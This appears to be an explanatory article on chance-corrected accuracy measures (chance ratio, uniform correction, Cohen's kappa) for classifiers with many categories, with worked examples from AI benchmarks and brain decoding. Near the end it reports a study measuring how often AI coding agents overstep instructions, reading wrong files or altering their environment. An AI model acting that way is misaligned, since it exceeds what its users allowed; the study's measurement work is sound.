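# Chance-corrected accuracy for AI classifiers with many categories: Cohen's kappa, informedness and related measures

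## What it means to beat chance with dozens of categories

Chance-corrected accuracy is a family of measures for classifiers, which assign each item to one of several categories. Random guessing gets some answers right, and these measures subtract that share from a classifier's score. The best known are Cohen's kappa and informedness. The simplest assumes a guesser who picks every category equally often. With two categories, the effect of guessing is hard to overlook because a coin toss is right half the time. With dozens of categories the effect is small, and people tend to report accuracy as a multiple of chance. For example, a system that picks the right one of 50 categories 10% of the time performs at "five times chance", since random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

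In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) tried to use recordings of the brain's magnetic field to identify which word a person was hearing. Their test has 50 candidate words and comes from *LibriBrain100* (2026), a dataset with about a hundred hours of such recordings. One of the scoring rules they compared put the right word first 12.30% of the time, averaged over the words, which is about six times the chance level of 2.00%. Whether that is a lot depends above all on two things the ratio leaves out: how common each category was in the test and what sort of guesser could have done as well.

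### The confusion matrix

Nearly all the measures start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true category received each predicted label. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 animal photographs into cats, dogs and foxes:

| | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cat | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| True dog | 12 | 15 | 3 | 30 |
| True fox | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
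| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The 40 + 15 + 5 = 60 right answers lie on the diagonal, so the accuracy (A), the share of test items given the right label, is 60%. The row totals give each category's prevalence, the share of test items that truly belong to it, which is 50% for cats, 30% for dogs and 20% for foxes. The column totals give the prediction shares, the share of the classifier's answers that name each category. These are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the classifier answers "cat" too often and "fox" too rarely. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, call the prediction share "bias", which here has nothing to do with unfairness.

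Recall is the share of a category's items that received that category's label. It runs along a row: 40 of 50 cats (80%), 15 of 30 dogs (50%), 5 of 20 foxes (25%). Accuracy is the average of these recalls weighted by prevalence, which means that good results on a large category can drown out failure on a small one. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, give a four-category example with an accuracy of 0.689 in which the classifier found only 5 of the 62 items in the smallest category. (Their tables have the true categories in the rows, like the one above. Opitz puts the predictions there, so it pays to check before reading off a recall.)

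A test set is balanced when every category has the same prevalence. Many benchmarks are deliberately balanced, but words, diseases and user requests occur at unequal rates.

### The chance ratio and its ceiling

Someone who picks among K categories at random, with equal probability, is right 1/K of the time, whatever the prevalences. This is the uniform chance level, 2% for 50 categories. The chance ratio divides accuracy by it:

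r = A ÷ (1/K) = A × K

The opening claim has r = 0.10 × 50 = 5. The photograph sorter has r = 0.60 × 3 = 1.8.

Suppose a guesser can rule out 40 of the 50 categories for each item, never ruling out the right one, and then picks at random among the remaining ten. This guesser is also right 10% of the time. So r = 5 amounts to cutting the number of possible categories to a fifth, which is real information and presumably part of the ratio's appeal.

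Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so r cannot exceed K, and the ratio therefore favours schemes with many categories. Twice chance is a perfect score with 2 categories but only 4% accuracy with 50. A two-category classifier that is right 90% of the time has r = 1.8, which is lower than the r = 2 of a 50-category classifier that is wrong 96% of the time. Raw accuracy has the opposite bias, which the ratio overcorrects. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) cites a point William Scott made in 1955 about people who label the same material: percentage agreement favours schemes with few categories, because labellers using them agree more often by chance.

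The value of r can rise even when the classifier doesn't change. If we add 50 labels that fit no item in the test set and that the classifier never uses, K rises from 50 to 100 and r from 5 to 10, but accuracy stays the same.

The ratio r barely changes when accuracy is already high, even if errors fall sharply. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified which of 94 language models a service was using from its one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance, so r was about 87. One answer to each of 96 questions raised accuracy to 98.4% and r to about 92.5. The error rate fell from 7.5% to 1.6%, but r rose by only 6%. By contrast, raising accuracy from 2% to 4% doubles r, although the classifier is still wrong 96% of the time.

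The same difficulty affects scores that allow several guesses. In Yang and Duan's experiments, a rule that ranks words by similarity had the right word among its top five 43.52% of the time and among its top ten 59.98% of the time. Chance is 10% and 20%, so the ratios are 4.4 and 3.0, where the highest possible ratios are 10 and 5. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cites another word-decoding result, a top-ten score of 37% among 250 candidates against 4% by chance, a ratio of about 9. This doesn't show that the decoder is three times as good as Yang and Duan's rule, because it chose from a longer list. The review also warns that neither a larger pool of candidates nor a higher top-ten score is enough to establish that a decoder recovers finer content.

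Dividing r by its ceiling, K, gives the accuracy, A. The ratio therefore adds no information beyond the accuracy and the number of categories, and readers cannot calculate the accuracy from r unless the report also gives K.

### Three classifiers with 50 categories

A second weakness has to do with where the right answers come from. Three invented classifiers, all with 50 categories, make it concrete.

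| Classifier | Test set | Behaviour | Accuracy | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-error | Balanced | Right on 10% of each category's items, errors spread evenly | 10% | 5 |
| Constant | One category holds 40% of the items | Always names that category | 40% | 20 |
| Group-only | Balanced, ten groups of five similar categories | Always finds the group, guesses within it | 20% | 10 |

The even-error classifier is the simplest example of the opening claim. For every category, it classifies 10% of the items correctly and spreads the other 90% evenly across the other 49 categories, about 1.8% to each.

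The constant classifier ranks first of the three invented classifiers by r, although it has no skill. It gives the same answer whatever the input, so its recall is 100% for one category and zero for the other 49, which share the remaining 60% of the items evenly. Its score of twenty times chance comes entirely from the make-up of the test set. Bleakley and Ramdas (2026) faced the same problem in a theoretical setting in *Extreme classification*, where they asked whether a classifier can beat chance after seeing a single example from each of two categories. They made the categories equally likely because, if one were known to be more likely, always naming it would give an accuracy above one half.

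The group-only classifier always narrows the 50 categories to the correct group of five but can't distinguish among those five, so it is right one time in five. Someone who was told the group and guessed at random within it would be right just as often.

Real systems can come fairly close to this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 language models from 11 companies and asked other models who wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, named the right company for 59.9% of the texts, and for 99.8% of those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the exact model for only 10.7%. The resemblance is imperfect because Fable 5.2 tended to name an older model from a company instead of guessing evenly among that company's models. Among 1,792 texts from models released in 2026,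 it got the exact model right once. Its accuracy also can't be expressed as an exact ratio to chance, because the prompt contained no list of candidates. The answer could be any model, so one in 34 is at best a rough chance level.

Parikh's method behaves differently when it has only five answers to work from. It identified the right model family 39.9% of the time and the exact model 28.1% of the time, so when the family was right, the exact model was also right about 70% of the time. Exact-model accuracy alone would not show that the two results reflect different kinds of knowledge.

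### The general form of a chance correction

The ratio divides by the chance level. A chance correction subtracts it and then rescales:

chance-corrected score = (A − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The term p_e, the expected agreement, is the accuracy that a chosen model of guessing would reach. The numerator is the classifier's accuracy minus p_e, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. However many categories there are, a perfect classifier scores 1, one at the chosen chance level scores 0, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative score. With p_e = 2%, the result in the opening claim becomes 0.08/0.98, or about 0.08, which sounds much less impressive than five times chance.

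The formula is much older than present-day AI. Examiners used it to correct multiple-choice marks for lucky guesses, and *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020) connects informedness to this practice. Several versions, including Cohen's kappa, date from the 1950s and 1960, when researchers who had two people label the same material needed to know how far their agreement exceeded chance. For a classifier, the true labels take the place of one of the two people. The two-category form of informedness came from diagnostic testing, where it measures how well a test separates the sick from the healthy.

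These versions differ mainly in how they define p_e, the expected accuracy. Powers points out that the formula accepts any definition. Given a measure's score and the accuracy, one can also solve for the p_e that the measure implies. This reveals what counts as guessing under that measure, even if its inventor never thought of it as a correction. The photograph sorter shows how much the score depends on the choice of p_e.

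| How the guesser picks a label | p_e | Corrected score at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every category equally often | 33.3% | 0.40 |
| In proportion to the prevalences | 38% | 0.35 |
| In proportion to the classifier's own prediction shares | 41% | 0.32 |
| Always the most common category | 50% | 0.20 |

The guesser says "cat" for 60% of the photographs without looking, and half of all photographs show cats, so it correctly guesses "cat" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of them. Dogs add 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and foxes 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which brings the total to 41%. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) uses this kind of guesser to study whether language models that accept sound pick up emotion from the voice or only from the words. It reports the guesser's expected accuracy next to each model's own, to separate the use of cues in the input from a tendency to favour certain answers.

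The gaps can be wider on real data. *Crystal Structure Based Graph Neural Network And LLM Multi-Modal Approach* (2026) sorts materials into four kinds of magnetic order, and the most common kind makes up 59.48% of its materials. Guessing each kind equally often gives 25% accuracy, guessing in proportion to the prevalences gives 46.13%, and always guessing the most common kind gives 59.48%. A classifier with 60% accuracy on those materials is therefore 35 percentage points above chance if chance means guessing evenly, but only about half a point above it if chance means always guessing the most common kind.

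The choice of p_e also determines whether a correction can change how classifiers rank. When p_e depends only on the true labels, it is the same for every classifier on a given test set, so the corrected scores rank classifiers exactly as accuracy does, as *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) notes. The order can change only if p_e also depends on how often each classifier predicts each category. The paper favors corrections of that kind for comparing classifiers, but with a reservation that applies to every row of the table above. How often a classifier makes a lucky guess depends on how that classifier works, so an accurate p_e would need a separate model of guessing for each one, and the paper expresses doubt that anyone could build them.

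## Correcting for uniform guessing

The simplest choice for the expected agreement p_e is the uniform chance level, 1/K, which makes the chance-corrected score the uniform correction, S. Examiners arrived at the same number by deducting marks for wrong answers.

### What a wrong answer costs in an exam

Suppose every question has K options and a candidate who doesn't know the answer picks one blindly. One such guess in K succeeds, so for each lucky hit the examiner can expect K − 1 misses. Taking off 1/(K − 1) of a mark for each miss cancels the lucky marks, and a blind guess earns nothing on average:

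(1/K) × 1 − ((K − 1)/K) × 1/(K − 1) = 0

Frary's (1988) *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* calls this procedure formula scoring. In one example, a candidate taking a 50-question test with five options per question gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. Since a blind guess is wrong four times out of five on average, 12 wrong answers suggest about 15 blind guesses, 3 of them correct. Subtracting those 3 lowers the score from 25 to 22.

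A classifier normally has to label every item, which makes the formula simpler. The share of right answers is A, the share of wrong ones is 1 − A, and the mark per item is

S = A − (1 − A)/(K − 1) = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The right-hand side is the general chance correction with p_e = 1/K. Frary notes that when examinees leave no questions blank, the corrected marks are only a linear rescaling of the number of correct answers.

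S would be the share of items the classifier labels correctly without guessing if it guessed evenly among all K categories on the rest. Frary rejects this reading for exams and calls the older name, "correction for guessing", a severe misnomer, because people who don't know an answer can often rule out some of the options. Someone who eliminates one of four options on 15 questions, then guesses among the other three, gets 5 right and 10 wrong on average. Their corrected score is 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ marks, even though they knew none of the answers. The group-only classifier does the same with 50 categories and gets S = 0.184, although it has to guess the exact category every time.

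### Why some exams dropped the deduction

Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, used to deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer on questions with four options and a quarter on questions with five, according to the blog College Explorations (2010). Both fractions equal 1/(K − 1). The College Board (2010), which runs the exams, ended the deduction in May 2011. Its spokesperson told a school newspaper, The Black and White, that counting only right answers would make it easier to compare scores on different versions of a test. The SAT, a college admissions test, also deducted a quarter of a point, and Inside Higher Ed described students playing "strategy games" about when they had eliminated enough options to make a guess worthwhile. Education Week (2014) reported that the College Board dropped that deduction too when it redesigned the SAT,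 to remove "extraneous test-taking strategies".

Frary points out that some candidates leave questions blank when they could have ruled out an answer, either because they are timid or because they wrongly believe that blind guessing lowers their expected score. They end up with fewer marks than they deserve. The research Frary reviewed also found that formula scoring had minimal benefits. Later work is more favourable to the deduction. *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* found in simulations that the best penalty was relatively high, because the harm to risk-averse students was small compared with the measurement error it prevented. In a model described by the Paris School of Economics, the two methods estimate ability about equally well.

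None of this counts against S for a classifier that must label every item, since it can't lose marks by declining to guess. A language model that may decline to answer is more like the exam candidate. But with 50 categories, the deduction would hardly discourage guessing, because a wrong answer loses only 1/49 of a mark and a guess raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 2% chance of being right.

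### From exam marks to agreement between labellers

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed S in 1954 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items. The share of items on which they agree takes the place of accuracy. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, says that S "has reappeared in many guises". Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, lists later versions of the same formula under other names, including Brennan and Prediger's from 1981 and the "free-marginal kappa" of 2005.

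In Warrens's example, two neurologists sorted 149 patients into four levels of certainty about a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the patients. Uniform guessing would give 25% agreement, so S = 0.18/0.75 = 0.24.

Brennan and Prediger considered Cohen's kappa appropriate when labellers know in advance how many items belong in each category. They recommended S, which sets chance agreement at 1/K, when labellers are free to use each category as often as they like. Most classifiers fit this second case because they aren't given the number of test items in each category. However, a classifier may have learned typical frequencies from its training data, which makes the distinction less clear.

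According to the ETS report, S assumes that, under chance, both labellers use all categories equally often. For a classifier, only the guesser has to meet this assumption, because guessing each category with equal probability gives an expected accuracy of 1/K whatever the prevalences.

Values of S for two people labeling the same items are not directly comparable with values for a classifier scored against correct labels, even if we assume that each either knows the label or guesses evenly among the categories. Suppose two people each know 80% of the labels, independently of each other. Both know the label for 64% of the items, so S is 0.64. A classifier that knows 80% of the labels gets S = 0.80, because only the classifier is guessing.

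### Two identities for the many-category case

Accuracy is the chance ratio divided by K. Putting r/K in place of A gives

S = (r − 1) / (K − 1)

The ratio is 1 for a uniform guesser and cannot exceed K, so S is the classifier's gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain. With 50 categories, a classifier that scores five times chance has S = (5 − 1)/(50 − 1) = 0.082.

The other identity follows from the exam formula by moving one term:

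A − S = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

The correction lowers accuracy by the error rate divided by the number of wrong categories. The reduction grows as the classifier gets worse, but for any classifier at or above uniform chance it is at most 1/K, which is 25 percentage points with four categories and two with 50.

| Categories | Accuracy | r | S | A − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
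| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 4% | 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 0.388 | 0.012 |

The two-category classifier with 90% accuracy has a lower ratio of accuracy to chance than the 50-category classifier with 4%, but its S is about forty times as high. When there are dozens of categories, S is mainly useful for showing that a classifier with a large ratio can still be far from perfect accuracy. Plain accuracy shows this nearly as well. A reader who knows that a classifier has 10% accuracy on 50 categories learns almost nothing more from its S of 0.082.

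Like the ratio, S can make a small improvement near chance look large. If accuracy with 50 categories rises from 3% to 4%, S doubles from 0.010 to 0.020. A report could truthfully say that the corrected score had doubled, but the absolute values show that the gain is small.

When there are many categories, S can barely fall below zero. Warrens gives its minimum as −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two categories and about −0.02 for 50. If the labels of an accurate two-category classifier are swapped by mistake, its score becomes strongly negative, and the cause is easy to guess. But if a bug shifts all 50 labels by one place, even a perfect classifier drops only to −0.02, which is close to the score of 0 expected from guessing.

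### A high score without skill

The constant classifier, which ignores its input, has a ratio of 20, so S = 19/49 = 0.388, well above the even-error classifier's 0.082 and the group-only classifier's 0.184.

S depends only on accuracy and the number of categories, so it can't correct for a classifier that always names the most common category. On any unbalanced test set, that classifier's accuracy is above 1/K and its S is above 0. With the four kinds of magnetic order in the previous section, it would get S = 0.46. On a balanced test set, S equals Cohen's kappa, and a constant answer gets S = 0 because it is right exactly 1/K of the time.

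A positive S shows that a classifier did better than uniform guessing. This is very easy when the test set has uneven category sizes, because always choosing the most common category is enough.

### How the list of categories changes the score

S also depends on which categories the evaluator counts. William Scott objected in 1955 that unused categories inflate it, and Warrens reports that a later author called this criticism misguided. With two categories and 60% accuracy, S is 0.20, and adding two labels that nobody uses raises it to 0.47. With 50 categories and 10% accuracy, adding 50 unused labels doubles the chance ratio but raises S only from 0.082 to 0.091. S cannot exceed the accuracy however many labels we add, and with dozens of categories it is already close to that limit, so the objection matters much less.

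Merging categories can change S far more. Warrens proves that if there are at least three categories and the labels aren't already perfect, some way of combining categories always raises S. He also proves that S rises when we combine categories the labellers often confuse. For the group-only classifier, merging each group of five into one category raises S from 0.184 to a perfect 1. Choosing the groups at random would produce no gain on average, because another of Warrens's theorems shows that S averaged over all possible ways of forming ten groups of five is still 0.184. But an evaluator who chooses the groups after looking at the errors can produce a large gain.

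Merging categories also causes trouble when a report scores each category separately. To score one category, evaluators commonly merge all the others into one, which creates a yes-or-no problem. Warrens does this for the neurologists and gets S values of 0.30, 0.17, 0.52 and 0.73. These average 0.43, but S for the full table is 0.24.

The gap is much larger with 50 categories. The even-error classifier mislabels 90% of the items, and each mistake counts as an error in two of the 50 yes-or-no problems, those for the correct category and the category chosen. The average error rate across the 50 problems is therefore 2 × 0.9/50 = 3.6%. Chance accuracy in a yes-or-no problem is 50% under the uniform correction, so the average S is 0.928, while the full table gives 0.082 for the same answers. Nearly all of the 0.928 comes from correctly withholding labels that each fit only one item in 50.

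### Averages over several benchmarks

AI developers mostly encounter the uniform correction when they average a model's results over several benchmarks. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions but well above the 10% expected from guessing on questions with ten options, so a plain average combines accuracies that aren't comparable. Rescaling each result to S first gives uniform guessing an expected score of zero on every task.

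This can change which model comes out ahead. Take two models and two tasks of equal weight:

| | Yes-or-no task | Ten-option task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, accuracy | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Model Y, accuracy | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Model X, S | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Model Y, S | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Model Y leads on average accuracy and model X leads on average S. The division in S causes this reversal, since subtracting the chance level takes the same amount off both models. Dividing turns one percentage point of accuracy into K/(K − 1) points of S, which is 2 points on a yes-or-no task, 1.11 with ten options and 1.02 with 50. Rescaling therefore gives the yes-or-no task almost twice the weight of a task with dozens of categories. One argument for this weighting is that lucky guesses hide half of any real difference between models on yes-or-no questions. But rescaling also doubles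 the noise in those scores, and someone who only wanted a common zero may not realise that the weights have changed.

The ranking also depends on whether we correct before or after averaging, although both procedures are described as "corrected for random guessing". Suppose the two tasks are halves of a single benchmark. Frary's method for tests that mix questions with different numbers of options marks each question separately, with a deduction that depends on that question's number of options. This reproduces the averages of 0.52 and 0.49. Alternatively, we could compute one accuracy for the whole benchmark and correct it with the average chance level, which is 30%. Model X then gets 0.35/0.70 = 0.50 and model Y gets 0.36/0.70 = 0.51, so Y is ahead again.

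Several large evaluation projects have averaged rescaled scores. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, put each task on a scale where 0 was a low reference score, typically that of random guessing, and 100 was a very good one. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing training datasets, used the plain uniform correction under the name "centered accuracy". The company Hugging Face applied the same correction in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from 2024 to 2025.

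The practice continued after the leaderboard ended. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) compared datasets of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text by training a small language model on each one and testing it. They followed the FineTasks scheme, a way of evaluating models in many languages, and rescaled the scores because the number of answer options varied. They averaged the corrected scores within each type of task, then across types, so that a type with many benchmarks would not dominate.

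Their best Hindi dataset raised the aggregate score from 0.080 to 0.089, which they report as a relative improvement of 11.6%. Relative improvement depends heavily on what level of performance is scored as zero. If all the tasks had four options, those two scores would correspond to accuracies of 31.0% and 31.7%, a relative improvement of about 2%. The datasets rank the same way on either scale, but the relative improvement is about five times as large on the corrected one. When models are this close to chance, it is safer to quote the absolute difference.

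### Two meanings of "acc_norm"

Published results often include a column called "acc_norm", short for normalised accuracy, which is usually adjusted for the length of the answer options rather than for chance. The name comes from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models. On many multiple-choice tasks, the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each additional word usually lowers the total probability. Bochkov (2026) explains in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* that "acc" uses the raw probabilities and "acc_norm" adjusts them for length. The adjustment can change which option the harness counts as the answer, but the result is still an ordinary accuracy,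 and uniform guessing still scores 1/K.

*Surpassing Scale by Efficiency* (Nandi, 2026), a paper about a small language model for Bangla, defines acc_norm as (acc − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which is the formula for S.

The identity for A − S shows that the correction never raises a score, so when a table has both columns, an acc_norm above acc cannot be S. In Bochkov's results, one model gets 18.4% for acc and 29.2% for acc_norm on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options. The uniform correction would have turned 18.4% into about −9%.

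Nandi's table has only one column, but its values also look like uncorrected accuracies. The Bangla model scores 0.545 on a translated version of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. If 0.545 were S, the model's accuracy would be 77%, higher than the 71% Bochkov lists on the English original for SmolLM2-360M, which has more than twice as many parameters. It seems much more likely that the Bangla model answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, which makes S only 0.09.

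This affects the paper's main claim, that the model matches others up to about seven times its size. If the scores are plain accuracies, all four models in the table are fairly close to chance on all four tests, and models near chance will have similar scores whatever their size. For example, the small model scores 0.237 on the Bangla version of MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 expected from guessing, assuming four options per question as in the English original.

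## Cohen's kappa and chance estimated from label frequencies

Cohen's kappa (κ) calculates the expected agreement, p_e, from how often each label occurs, so a classifier can't score well by always giving the same answer, as it can under the uniform correction.

### Two raters and no answer key

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 for pairs of raters, such as two clinicians who diagnose the same patients. Neither rater's labels serve as the correct answers.

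In the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, the statistician Kilem Gwet uses data that Fenning and colleagues collected on 223 psychiatric patients. Each patient had one diagnosis from ordinary clinical practice and another from strictly applying research criteria.

| | Research: schizophrenia | Research: bipolar | Research: depression | Research: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
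| Clinical: schizophrenia | 40 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 65 |
| Clinical: bipolar | 4 | 25 | 1 | 5 | 35 |
| Clinical: depression | 4 | 2 | 21 | 9 | 36 |
| Clinical: other | 17 | 13 | 12 | 45 | 87 |
| Total | 65 | 46 | 38 | 74 | 223 |

The two methods agree on the 40 + 25 + 21 + 45 = 131 patients on the diagonal, or 58.7%. To find p_e, we multiply the two methods' shares for each label. Both methods diagnose schizophrenia in 29.1% of patients, which gives 0.291 × 0.291 = 8.5%. Bipolar disorder adds 3.2%, depression 2.8% and "other" 12.9%, for a total of 27.4%. Then

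κ = (0.587 − 0.274) / (1 − 0.274) = 0.43

In general, if one rater gives label k to a share p_k of the items and the other gives it to a share q_k, then

p_e = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K

If the research diagnoses were shuffled randomly among the patients, 27.4% of the patients would, on average, still have two matching diagnoses.

Cohen described κ as the proportion of agreement "after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Gwet objects that multiplying the shares gives a probability of agreement only if the two ratings are independent, and raters who examine the same patients are not independent. This is a fair objection to reading p_e as the share of the 131 matches that occurred by chance, but p_e is still valid as a benchmark because the shuffled list would match 27.4% of the time.

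### When one rater is the answer key

For a classifier, p_k becomes the prevalence of category k, and q_k becomes its prediction share. The arithmetic stays the same. The photograph sorter's corrected score of 0.32, calculated with p_e = 41%, was its κ.

What changes is the meaning of a difference in label frequencies. Two clinicians can reasonably disagree about how common depression is. When a classifier uses a label too often or too rarely, some of its answers must be wrong. Yet such a mismatch can lower p_e and so raise κ. Suppose 80% of incoming messages are ordinary and 20% are urgent, and three classifiers all have 80% accuracy:

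| Classifier | Share labelled "urgent" | p_e | κ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers "urgent" | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Finds half of the urgent messages | 20% | 68% | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Finds all of the urgent messages | 40% | 56% | 0.545 | 0.60 |

The third classifier wrongly labels a quarter of the ordinary messages as urgent, so it uses that label twice as often as it should. It still gets the highest κ, because shuffling its answers would produce the fewest matches.

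A common complaint about κ is that, for the same observed agreement, it is higher when raters use labels at different rates. Artstein and Poesio defend κ with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. The two rarely agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two like-minded analysts. This argument only partly applies to classifiers. Finding every urgent message is harder than labeling none as urgent, and κ reflects that. But whether false alarms are better than missed messages depends on how much harm each does, which κ doesn't take into account.

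### On a balanced test set, kappa is the uniform correction

When every category has the same prevalence, p_k = 1/K for all of them, and

p_e = (1/K)q₁ + (1/K)q₂ + … + (1/K)q_K = (1/K)(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K) = 1/K

The last step works because the classifier gives each item exactly one label, so its prediction shares add up to 1. The expected agreement is therefore 1/K, and κ equals S exactly, whichever labels the classifier prefers and even if it never uses some of them.

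| Example classifier | Accuracy | p_e | S | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-error (balanced) | 10% | 2% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Group-only (balanced) | 20% | 2% | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Constant (one category holds 40%) | 40% | 40% | 0.388 | 0 |

The constant classifier finally gets the score it deserves. Shuffling identical answers changes nothing, so its accuracy always equals p_e.

On a balanced benchmark with dozens of categories, then, κ barely differs from raw accuracy, just like S. Reporting κ to guard against a classifier that predicts some categories too often adds no protection beyond what the balanced test set already provides.

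A slightly more general formula shows when κ and S part:

p_e = 1/K + the sum over all categories of (p_k − 1/K)(q_k − 1/K)

Each term in the sum multiplies how overrepresented a category is in the test set by how overused it is in the answers. If either set of frequencies is uniform, every term is zero. Classifiers usually overuse the categories that are common in the test set, which raises p_e above 1/K. If a classifier overuses rare categories instead, p_e falls below 1/K and κ is higher than S.

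### The ceiling on kappa

A classifier that uses labels at the wrong rates can't be perfect, as Powers notes. The number of items it gets right in a category can't exceed the number that belong there or the number it gave that label. For the photograph sorter, at most 50% of the photographs can be correctly labelled cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes, or 90% in all. With p_e at 41%, the highest possible κ is 0.49/0.59 = 0.83.

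The maximum κ can be much lower with many categories. Suppose a classifier is tested on a balanced set with 50 categories but uses only 25 of the labels, each equally often. Its accuracy can't exceed 50%, so its κ can't exceed 0.49.

Some researchers divide κ by its ceiling. For two human raters, this separates disagreement about individual cases from disagreement about how often to use each label, but for a classifier it is usually a mistake, because leaving labels unused is a failure of the classifier. In the example with three message classifiers, the one that finds every urgent message has a κ of 0.545, which is its ceiling. Dividing κ by the ceiling would give it a perfect score of 1 even though a fifth of its answers are wrong.

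### How far uneven categories raise the chance level

If a classifier uses each label about as often as that category occurs, p_e is roughly the sum of the squared prevalences. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same p_e.

In the constant classifier's test set, the squared prevalences add up to 16.7%, so for κ its 50 categories are equivalent to about six equally common ones. In text, the second most common word is typically about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. Fifty categories with that pattern have a chance level of 8.0%, the same as 12 or 13 equally common categories. If one label covers 80% of the items, the equivalent number is below two, however many other labels there are.

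A report that calculates the chance ratio by dividing accuracy by 2%, because there are 50 labels, may therefore be using a chance level that is too low by a factor of four, eight or thirty.

### High agreement with a low kappa

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to cases in which two raters agree on nearly everything but have a low κ. This became known as the prevalence paradox. It is easy to reproduce with a test that is right 90% of the time on positive items and 90% of the time on negative ones, whatever their mix:

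| Positive items | Accuracy | p_e | κ | Share of positive answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50.0% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 64.4% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 5% | 90% | 82.4% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 88.4% | 0.14 | 8% |

The score falls from 0.80 to 0.14 even though the test itself never changes, so κ doesn't measure a fixed property of the classifier. It is also unsafe to compare values of κ from test sets with different proportions of positives. But the last column shows that the fall reflects a real problem for users. When positives are rare, most positive answers are false alarms, so acting on one is usually a mistake.

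Chance agreement can be high even with dozens of categories if one of them, such as "other" or "none", is very common. For example, suppose customer messages have 50 possible labels. "Other" is correct for 80% of the messages, and 49 specific complaints share the remaining 20% evenly. A classifier answers "other" 90% of the time and spreads its remaining answers evenly across the specific labels. It correctly labels 78% of all messages as "other" and names the right complaint for another 4%, so its accuracy is 82%. Because p_e is 72%, κ is only 0.36, whereas the same accuracy on a balanced test set would give κ = 0.82.

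The lower number is more useful because always answering "other" would give 80% accuracy. The classifier correctly identifies only one in five of the specific complaints, which are presumably the reason for having 49 labels.

Artstein and Poesio defend low values of κ on similar grounds. When one category is very common, indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement, so the real test is whether raters agree on the rare categories. They work this out for two raters who use a rare label equally often. If both give it to a share δ of the items, and each gives it alone to a further share ε, then

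κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε)

When both shares are small, the second term has little effect on κ. The first term is the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. If the two never give the rare label to the same item, δ is zero and κ is just below zero, however often they agree on the other items. For example, if ε is 1%, they agree on 98% of the items and κ is −0.01.

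### Kappas near zero for rare violations

Those exact numbers appeared in October 2026 in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, where Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents that write software overstep their instructions. For some kinds of misbehaviour, they used an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output. They first compared three candidate judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 runs.

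| Judge | Read the wrong files | Failed the task | Altered its environment | Wasted resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 72.0% (0.37) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

*Agreement with people, with κ in brackets.*

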